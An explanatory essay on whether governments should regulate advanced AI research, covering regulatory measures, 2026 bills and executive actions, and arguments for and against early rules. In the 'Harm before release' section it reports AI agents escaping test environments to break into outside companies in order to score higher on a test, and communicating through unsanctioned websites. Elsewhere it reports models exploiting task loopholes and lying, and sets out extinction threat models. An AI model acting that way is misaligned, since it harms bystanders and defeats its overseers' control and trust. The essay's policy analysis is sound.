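# Government regulation of advanced AI research: the arguments for and against, and the risk that published rules reveal dangerous research

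## What it means to regulate AI research

Regulation of AI research is government control over the work that produces new AI systems. Product rules take effect when a system reaches a customer, while research rules apply earlier, to the training of a model, the experiments that come before training, and sometimes what a scientist may publish. Governments have long regulated products that happen to contain AI. Whether they should also regulate the research became a political issue only recently, although a small literature on the question goes back to at least 2010.

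The rules in dispute mainly concern frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable general-purpose models. Some aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work about as well as people can, or superintelligence, which would far exceed people in most of that work. Supporters of early rules fear that such a system could do great harm before anyone sells it. Opponents doubt the danger, or doubt that a government could write rules that reduce it.

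### From an idea to a product

Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer thinks of a new way to train models. A model is a very large collection of numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers, using a vast number of examples, until the model performs well. In her method, the model writes its own practice problems, attempts them, and learns only from the attempts that a separate program marks correct. So far she has only a few pages of notes. She then tests the method on a small model, using a handful of chips for a week. The model reaches its usual score with a tenth of the usual computation, and she writes a paper about the method.

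A research restriction is a rule about which questions people may study or which results they may publish. An agency could attach conditions to a researcher's grant, if she has one, make her apply to a panel before she starts, or order her not to publish. A legislature could forbid anyone to study the question. Such rules are hard to enforce while the work is still research, because a week of computing on a handful of chips looks much the same from outside whatever the chips are computing.

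In the development stage, her employer uses the method to train a large model. The work now needs a data centre, thousands of chips and weeks or months of electricity, and these purchases leave records. A government can require a licence before the training run begins, or limit the run's size. Lawmakers usually decide which runs to regulate by setting a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the United States House of Representatives, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The rival Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets it at 10^25, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

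Such a threshold can miss models trained with the invented method. Suppose the old method needed 3 × 10^26 operations to reach some level of ability, and the new one needs a tenth of that, 3 × 10^25. A law with its threshold at 10^26 covers the old run but misses the new one, though the two models are equally capable. A threshold of 10^25 covers both. Improvements that reach the same capability with less computing, or more capability with the same computing, are called algorithmic progress. They are a good reason to let an official move the threshold, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have an official do so every year.

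For a while, only the company's staff use the finished model, to write code, run experiments and look for weaknesses in software. A law about products doesn't apply yet because no customer has the model, but a model with access to the company's computers and the internet can already do damage. A rule for this internal-use stage might require tests before employees get access, human supervision of the model, or a report to an agency when something goes wrong.

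A company's internal use of its own model can also be research. If a researcher asks a new model to look for the next training method and it finds one, an AI system has helped to build a better AI system. When this happens repeatedly with little human involvement, it is usually called recursive self-improvement. A government that limits how a company uses its own model may therefore be limiting research, even if the statute does not mention research.

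Release is the last stage. If the company keeps the model on its own machines and sells access, an agency can still order it to switch the model off. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) for anyone to download, a later order can't recall the copies already made. Pre-release tests, licences and liability for damage all apply to this stage.

### Measures from the weakest to the strongest

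"Regulation" covers a wide range of things a government might do, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. In rough order of strength, the main measures are these:

1. Funding of safe projects: the state pays for research that aims to make AI safe, and forbids nothing.
2. Disclosure: a developer must publish, or file with an agency, an account of how it tests its models and what risks it has found.
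3. Incident reporting: a developer must tell an agency, within a fixed time, when a system has caused serious harm or come close to it.
4. Outside audit: someone independent of the developer checks whether its safeguards work.
5. Review boards: a panel examines a project before it starts, and can attach conditions or refuse.
6. Approval regulation: a developer needs a government licence before training or releasing a model.
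7. Compute caps: nobody may spend more than a fixed amount of computation on a training run.
8. Research bans: the law forbids work on some question or method at any scale.
9. Classification: the state makes a body of research secret and lets only cleared people see it or work on it.

The biggest step on this ladder is from the outside audit to the review board, because a board can stop work that an auditor can only report on. The rest of the order is approximate. A review board that only asks for more paperwork restricts research less than an audit backed by heavy fines, and a licence granted to every applicant restricts it less than either. Classification is at the top because it takes away the public's knowledge of the research as well as the freedom to do it, though it may allow the few people with clearance to do more than a ban would.

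Some powers do not fit on a scale from mild to strict regulation. For example, a minister or agency head may have authority to halt a particular model in an emergency, even under an otherwise mild regime. Crossing a compute threshold brings duties, such as an audit or a licence application, whereas crossing a compute cap is an offence.

### The early literature

People were arguing about these measures long before any AI model was advanced enough to be worth licensing. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, describes proposals from 2010 to 2015. In 2010, McGinnis wanted the government to leave AGI development unregulated and fund projects that aimed at safe AGI, partly because he expected rivalry between nations to make any rules ineffective. In 2012, Yampolskiy and Fox proposed boards to review research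 that might lead to AGI, similar to the institutional review boards that oversee research in medicine and the social sciences at universities. In 2015, Kaushal and Nolan, like McGinnis, preferred public funding, possibly through an "AI Manhattan Project" for work that met particular criteria.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) lists these proposals under the heading "Regulate research", along with several that went further. Yampolskiy and Fox's boards would have encouraged safety research and had powers ranging from supervision and funding limits to complete bans. Posner wanted a federal board to review scientific projects in dangerous areas and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. Wilson had perhaps the most detailed plan, an international treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research gave a "reasonable level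 of concern". If it did, member states would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit it. The treaty also provided for oversight of scientific publications, which few other proposals of that period addressed.

Others in the survey wanted no regulator. Legg suggested an organisation that would fund safe AGI the way a venture capitalist funds start-ups, backing promising teams and cutting off those that stalled. Goertzel and Pitt favoured open-source development. They doubted that governments would act before an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made it obvious to politicians and the public that AGI was possible, and they worried that negotiating a treaty after that might take longer than the remaining technical work.

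Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation, mainly because they thought an arms race between AGI developers would be one of the worst possible outcomes, though they had some hesitation about what kind of regulation to support. They thought AGI regulation was unlikely in the near future because most academics did not take the threat seriously. That was reasonable in 2014 but is now out of date, since a bill to ban superintelligence is before both houses of Congress. Their forecast that rules on AI applications would probably not carry over to basic AGI research has held up much better.

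### Where the law stands in December 2026

Federal policy on frontier AI in the United States still rests largely on voluntary commitments. Democrats will take control of Congress from the Republicans in January, having won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump remains in office and has opposed most restrictions on the industry. Republican leaders have mostly agreed with him. Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies in September, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). A few Republicans have since backed proposals for binding rules. Lawmakers have no clear consensus on the core of a bill, or on whether it should preempt (override) state law (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats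 set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, is mostly about defending the computer systems of government and critical infrastructure against attack. Only one section sets out a process for frontier models, and it concerns the government's access to them before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask about a model that is still in development and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, but neither is required. Under a further clause, nothing in the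 section authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The clause limits how agencies can interpret the order, but Congress can still create a licence by statute.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer can decline to take part in the voluntary design. It also mentions that the administration has gone well beyond its own order in at least one case, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. So the official rejection of licensing is a poor guide to what the government will do when a particular model alarms officials.

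Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would legally require advanced models to be approved before release, with independent verification organisations doing the testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as effectively formalising the administration's current approach. Because the bill would license releases, it would not affect the invented training method until the company wanted to sell something made with it.

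The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, covers the training of AI models as well as their deployment. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* adds that nobody can enforce it in court, though its measures may later become law. The companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) during both stages. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee then check the monitoring in turn.

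There is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company has considerable say in what its audit means. At a White House meeting on December 3, the signatories did at least accept deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*: an external auditor by December 31 and minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027.

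Binding duties on American developers come mostly from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect at the start of 2027. Both statutes rely on disclosure and reporting, and neither requires a licence or bans any line of research. Even these requirements can meet federal resistance. Broadband Breakfast reports that a Utah bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from developers above 10^26 operations passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

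In the European Union, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, testing models itself, imposing fines and ordering models off the European market. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research and, more broadly, research and testing done before a model goes on the market. A company that plans to sell a large model therefore comes under the Act, though its researchers' experiments with toy models do not.

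Two American bills would regulate more of what happens inside companies. The FRONTIER Act began in June 2026 as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require incident reports, independent audits and regular safety assessments. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, it would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan has since reworked the bill so that it would not override stricter state laws, and Lau and colleagues report that the new version adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the least prescriptive of the three main bills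 because it has no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closer to regulating research itself. (Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same name.) Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also require a company to keep a specified level of human oversight and to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would let the office in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit might also restrict the invented method, if its tenfold saving in computation pushed the company's next model past the limit, even though nobody had forbidden the method itself.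 Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the most severe bill now in Congress. The Standard reports that the House version would stop all training, modification and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The bill would also outlaw superintelligence, defined to include any AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, and people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans another bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist.

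The researcher's week-long experiment on a handful of chips would fall far below the 10^25 threshold, so the pause would not apply to it. The permanent ban might, because it also restricts systems that could help create superintelligence, and a model that sets its own practice problems might qualify. Her paper seems less likely to be restricted than her experiment, because the published accounts of these bills describe nothing like the oversight of scientific publications that Wilson wanted in his treaty.

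## The case for regulating before harm occurs

Governments usually regulate a dangerous technology after a disaster. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the United States created its Federal Aviation Administration in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and passed the Dodd-Frank Act on banking only after unemployment in the Great Recession had peaked. Bills that cover the training and internal use of AI models would depart from this habit, since no AI system has yet caused a disaster on that scale. The argument for acting early has five premises:

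1. An advanced AI system could do enormous and irreversible harm, mostly to people outside the company that built it.
2. Liability law acts after the harm, and cannot make a company pay more than it owns.
3. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so none can do it for long.
4. Checks at release come too late, because companies run their models before they sell them.
5. A limit on computing alone would leak, because better methods produce the same capability with fewer chips.

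Someone who accepts all five has a reason to restrict some AI research as well as the largest training runs, and someone who accepts only two or three may still have a reason to support milder rules.

### How large the harm could be

A company deciding whether to run a risky experiment weighs its own possible gain against its own possible loss. If most of the damage would fall on strangers, the company counts only a fraction of the harm. Economists call the uncounted part an externality, and the usual example is a factory that pollutes a river. Even careful managers who estimate the danger perfectly can take more risk than everyone else would want.

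The damage an AI system could do is much harder to estimate. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a route to human extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt. Their starting point is that nobody can determine a model's aims by inspecting the numbers it learned in training. Today's models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. A far more capable system with unintended aims might wipe people out to stop them from building a competitor, or might destroy what people need to live while pursuing something else, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

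Experts give very different odds of this. MIRI's *Summary* of the proposed agreement calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. AP reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues cite this as a sign of widespread concern, but about 62% gave lower odds. Outside the field, President Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover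 a "hoax" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

These numbers are guesses, and many come from people who build the technology or campaign against it. Still, supporters of regulation do not need the high estimates to make their case. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and Scher and colleagues argue that regulators of nuclear power and other industries take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than 10%. But anyone can attach a small probability to an imagined catastrophe and multiply, so the probability needs some evidence behind it. There is good evidence that current models sometimes do what their developers tried to prevent, but much less evidence that the same behavior in a more capable system would lead to extinction.

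Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them, so it should not be treated as a roll of dice with fixed odds. If he is right, a legislator should ask how much a particular rule would reduce the risk and what burdens it would impose. A disclosure law imposes so little burden that it is worth having even if the risk is small. A halt lasting decades would delay medicines and other benefits, so its supporters have to show that the risk is substantial, which is the point experts disagree about most.

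### Liability and insurance

Liability could in principle give a company a reason to prevent harm to others by making it pay for all the damage it does. No agency would have to decide in advance which experiments are too dangerous.

But a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion plans a project with one chance in a thousand of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage (the probability times the amount) is $50 billion. The company's expected loss is only $1 billion, because it goes bankrupt after paying the first trillion. A $10 billion safeguard that removes the risk would be well worth the money for society, but it would cost shareholders more than it saves them. If the project caused human extinction, no court would be left to hold the company liable.

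Liability works better for smaller disasters. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's warning that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents (AI systems that act on their own) could set up persistent networks of hijacked computers, called botnets, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A trillion-dollar company might be able to pay for that, but the victims would have to prove whose agents did it.

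Legislators could also strengthen liability by holding developers responsible without proof of carelessness, or by requiring them to carry insurance. An insurer would charge more for a riskier project and might insist on inspections, so the company would bear some of the cost before any accident. However, insurers can go bankrupt too, and they normally set prices from past claims, which do not exist for a catastrophe of this kind. Compulsory insurance would itself be a form of regulation before harm, with insurers instead of officials deciding which projects could go ahead.

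Courts could also charge extra for small accidents that could have been large ones. In the example above, liability leaves $49 trillion of the damage uncovered. If a thousand minor accidents happen for every catastrophe, adding $49 billion to the bill for each minor accident would make up the difference. But a court would have to impose that sum for, say, a break-in that cost the victim a few million dollars. It would also have to know how often such break-ins turn into catastrophes, and the experts disagree about that.

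Strong liability for AI developers has barely been tested. Nemitz (2026) recounts in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* that California's SB 1047 would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms, but OpenAI opposed the bill and the governor vetoed it. Liability might deter much of the damage that a company could afford to pay for. It is not enough for losses beyond what the company could pay, which are also the losses that most worry supporters of early regulation.

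### Whether a company can slow down alone

MacCarthy and Beier describe the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's sensible choice leads to a result that neither wants. Suppose two companies would both prefer a joint slowdown to an all-out race. A company that races will win the market if its rival slows down and avoid being left behind if its rival races, so each company races whatever it expects the other to do.

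Anthropic eased its own safety rules in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request was modest, because they wanted only the ability to slow down if it became necessary (Nolan, 2026).

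By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry now needed to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, setting common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then coordinating with other governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, the one step it could take alone. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies "are legally challenging, and will require government support", probably because antitrust law limits agreements between competitors.

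OpenAI had already gone further by asking for legislation. In the company's September 9 statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that AI's growing role in AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reports, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

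If the chief executives mean what they say, they may not be in a true prisoner's dilemma. A company that would rather slow down with its rivals than win the race has no reason to cheat. It only needs to know that the others have slowed down too, which embedded evaluators could confirm without any law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised to adopt the evaluators. But Elon Musk, who also endorsed Amodei's essay, added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. One large company that kept going would be enough to restart the race.

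Companies did stop work in 2026 without a law, which is the best evidence against the premise that they need one to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Altman, an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had forced the company to pause its model training. In August, OpenAI announced a pause in its frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It paused again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on October 1. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted some cybersecurity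 evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Six companies then signed the White House accord.

Companies can slow down alone for a while, but these pauses lasted days or weeks and followed accidents in the companies' own testing and training. A company that has just broken into someone else's computers has self-interested reasons to stop, such as lawsuits and its reputation. Stopping for a year because of an accident that hasn't happened is much harder. OpenAI also judged for itself when it was safe to resume. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several vulnerabilities in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The voluntary accord is too new to provide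 much evidence.

There are also reasons to be suspicious when companies ask for regulation. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes OpenAI's statement as a reversal and reports that critics close to the White House think the companies want rules that raise costs for smaller competitors. Lehane answers that the rules should apply only to the handful of companies at the frontier. He also praised state legislation, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president helps fund a political committee that is trying to override state AI laws.

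The companies' requests are therefore a poor guide to which rules Congress should write. They are better evidence that voluntary restraint has limits, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors are usually put off when a company says it can't manage its risks alone. This evidence is still imperfect, because a company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising it.

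### Harm before release

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Both companies were bystanders to an experiment, not customers using a defective product.

More cases came to light over the following weeks. OpenAI's agents had used more than 10 other websites for unsanctioned communication and turned a German website into a bulletin board for AI agents, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Company officials had known about the German site for weeks without disclosing it. Anthropic announced in July that its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed a fourth case in September. MacCarthy and Beier also describe attacks on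 government websites in Australia and the United States. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

MacCarthy and Beier stress that the companies had not released the models involved, so safeguards for customers made no difference. Officials were restricting releases at the time. The administration made Anthropic suspend access to its Fable model in June. It also apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former Trump White House staff member. These restrictions did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July, which came from OpenAI's own testing.

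Breaking into computers is already illegal, so an opponent could argue that new rules are unnecessary. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes intentional unauthorised access a crime, and victims can sue for their losses. However, the published accounts describe badly contained tests, and the Act would be hard to apply to them because a prosecutor would need to show that a person had meant the break-in to happen. A negligence lawsuit seems more promising, but it comes after the damage and depends on the victim finding out. Lehane supports a legal duty to notify victims promptly in writing, which would at least deal with the problem of victims not finding out.

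Another reply is that the incidents were ordinary engineering failures with limited damage, and that the companies are fixing them. MacCarthy and Beier agree that better containment might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they think a sufficiently powerful model might escape the best containment now available, so they would not rely on it indefinitely. OpenAI's experience partly supports their view. When the company had teams of agents test its defences in the autumn, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, though they could not easily have hidden this from the company's monitors.

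This premise has the most direct evidence of the five, because AI agents have already harmed outsiders before being released, though not catastrophically. The evidence supports rules about how companies contain, monitor and test their models in-house, but it is little help in deciding which questions researchers should be free to study.

### Why a limit on computing might leak

Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to control, because their chips come from very few suppliers. MIRI's *Summary* notes that Nvidia designs most of those chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC's machines come from a single company, ASML. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

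The researcher's tenfold saving would weaken this limit, like any compute threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, five times the proposed maximum, but with her method an equally capable model would need only half the maximum. After a second tenfold improvement, a training run within the limit could match a model that once took 5 × 10^25 operations.

Officials could respond by lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more people under the rule. MIRI's draft agreement would allow clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about what a well-funded university laboratory has, to operate outside monitored facilities. Each chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks. Any limit much below 10^22 would have to apply to computers that nobody tracks.

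For this reason, MIRI's draft also restricts research, including work on training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to build systems approaching superintelligence. An international body could monitor or prohibit such research, while narrow work on subjects such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. The researcher's small experiment would fall below every threshold in the agreement, but this clause might still make it illegal.

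Defenders of chip controls can accept that chip limits are imperfect and still think they are enough. Researchers need chips to find and test new methods, so a cap on chips slows algorithmic progress too. Some methods that work on a small model fail on a large one, and under a strict cap nobody could legally test which ones fail. MIRI itself thinks limits on training runs "would be a solid start".

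Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science. The comparison partly favours the defender because, by their account, building the atomic bomb took enormous infrastructure even though much of the science was public before the war. However, the comparison fails in that a bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, while nobody knows of a similar minimum for a dangerous AI model.

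How much the leak matters depends on how long the limit has to last. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years would allow a great deal of safety work, and chip controls with an adjustable threshold might hold for that long. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Over such a period even slow improvements in method would add up, and a limit on computing alone would probably fail. (How fast computing needs are actually falling is a question for a later section.)

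### How much each rule requires

The case for incident reporting depends very little on this argument. AI agents have already entered the systems of people who knew nothing about the tests, and those people should be told, whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction. The case for requiring safety tests before internal use also depends on the claims that a future accident could be much worse and that the threat of lawsuits will not be enough to prevent it.

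Training licences and computing caps also rely on the premise about competition. If all the companies slowed down when they should, a voluntary standard with good inspectors would be enough and would cost less. Their record in 2026 suggests that they will stop briefly after an accident, and gives little reason to expect more.

Only research restrictions depend on the claim that limits on computing power would not be fully effective. They also depend on the other four premises, so they are harder to justify than any milder rule. If each of the five premises were 80% likely to be true and independent of the others, the probability that all five are true would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. The premises are not independent, because someone convinced that superintelligence is close will probably find most of them more plausible. But a person can accept nearly everything that supporters of reporting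 rules and internal testing believe and still doubt the case for restricting research.

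## The case for waiting

A person can take the danger of AGI seriously and still think it is too early to regulate the research. A rule written now may restrict the wrong methods, and Congress may find it hard to repeal even after the mistake becomes obvious. In the meantime the rule would delay useful work. People who favour waiting usually add that existing law and stronger defences can handle the harms that appear. Few of them object to incident reports or other information gathering, so the dispute is mostly about review boards, licences, compute caps and research bans.

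### Aiming at the wrong target

Nobody knows which methods will lead to AGI, and officials who had guessed in the past would probably have guessed wrong. If the United States had set up review boards in 2012, when Yampolskiy and Fox proposed them, the reviewers would have looked first at projects that called themselves AGI research, such as OpenCog, Ben Goertzel's attempt to build a general mind out of many cooperating programs. That same year, three researchers in Toronto trained a neural network to label photographs, and its success persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks, which every frontier developer now trains. In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models, and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. A board looking for AGI research would have had little reason to stop either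 project.

Rules can still go out of date quickly, even though regulators now have a better idea of where to look. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as hiring or border control. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no single intended use, so lawmakers wrote separate rules for general-purpose models before passing the Act in 2024. In January 2025, about six months before those rules and their threshold of 10^25 operations took effect, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the European threshold. Part of R1's ability came from working through problems at length before answering, and the threshold does not count that computation.

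However, the Act lets the Commission designate a smaller model as a systemic risk and change the threshold without a new law. R1 is therefore better evidence against fixed thresholds than against early rules. Scher and colleagues treat this kind of technical change as a reason to limit training soon, because the limits will achieve less if models come to gain more of their ability from computation at the time of use.

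### How hard a bad rule is to remove

Repealing a federal statute takes the same votes as passing one, and some companies that have already paid to comply may want newer competitors to pay too. Companies can also build their products around a law's definitions. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn in *AI as Normal Technology* that regulation might "prematurely freeze" business models and product categories. For example, a law might distinguish only between fully automated decisions and all others. A company that invented a good way for people to supervise an AI system part of the time would then get no credit for it. Narayanan and Kapoor use such examples to argue for flexible rules, not for having none.

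Governments sometimes withdraw rules about technology. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that the government always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that courts and the executive branch eventually rolled these restrictions back, and that encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. The rollback took most of the decade. Withdrawal can also be much faster. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the requirement in January 2025. Neither reversal required Congress to repeal a statute, which would have been harder.

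### What a delay would cost

Suppose an AI system would discover a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. If research rules delay the system by two years, 200,000 people die who would have lived. Nobody can identify those people, so nobody will blame the regulator for their deaths. Officials who are blamed for accidents but not for delayed treatments have a reason to be too cautious.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of how technology spreads makes this loss look smaller, at least for a short delay. They think AI will change the economy slowly, because companies first have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy existing regulations. If they are right, hospitals and businesses can keep finding new benefits in existing models for years, and would lose little at first if the next model were delayed. A pause would do the most harm if new capabilities led to cures almost immediately.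 People who expect superintelligence soon are more likely to believe that, so they should consider the benefits of fast progress as well as its dangers.

### Defences instead of restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that research could show the true risk is zero. They think it is like the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is different, because no amount of observation today will settle it. In their view, governments should pay for research into misalignment before they restrict anyone's freedom on the basis of a guess.

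They also have reasons to expect reassuring results. Organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work, so a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early. A system that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards would be harder to catch, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for signs of it.

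The asteroid comparison has a weakness. Astronomers had seven years to measure YR4, and observing it did not make an impact more likely. AI developers learn how more capable systems behave largely by building them, which is the activity in dispute. The argument about gradual trust also offers little reassurance about the test stage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, when they had not been given important work.

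Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for risks that turn out to be real by building resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Their main example is computer security. When worms spread across the internet and caused billions of dollars of damage, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved their operating systems and distributed fixes faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders have made good use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor propose screening orders for synthetic biology and tracking dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. These measures work regardless of which AI model the attacker uses, if any.

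A limit on who can build powerful models, by contrast, depends on a single barrier, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that one breakthrough in cheap training could remove it. The researcher's tenfold saving would be such a breakthrough, and a country that had relied on the barrier would have few other defences ready.

Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies favour the attacker, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders eventually win, AI may for a time be able to attack systems that nobody has yet secured. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They recall that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They disagree with Scher and colleagues about the worst that could happen during that time. The shopping sites came back within days, but a society might not recover from an engineered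 pandemic and would certainly not recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

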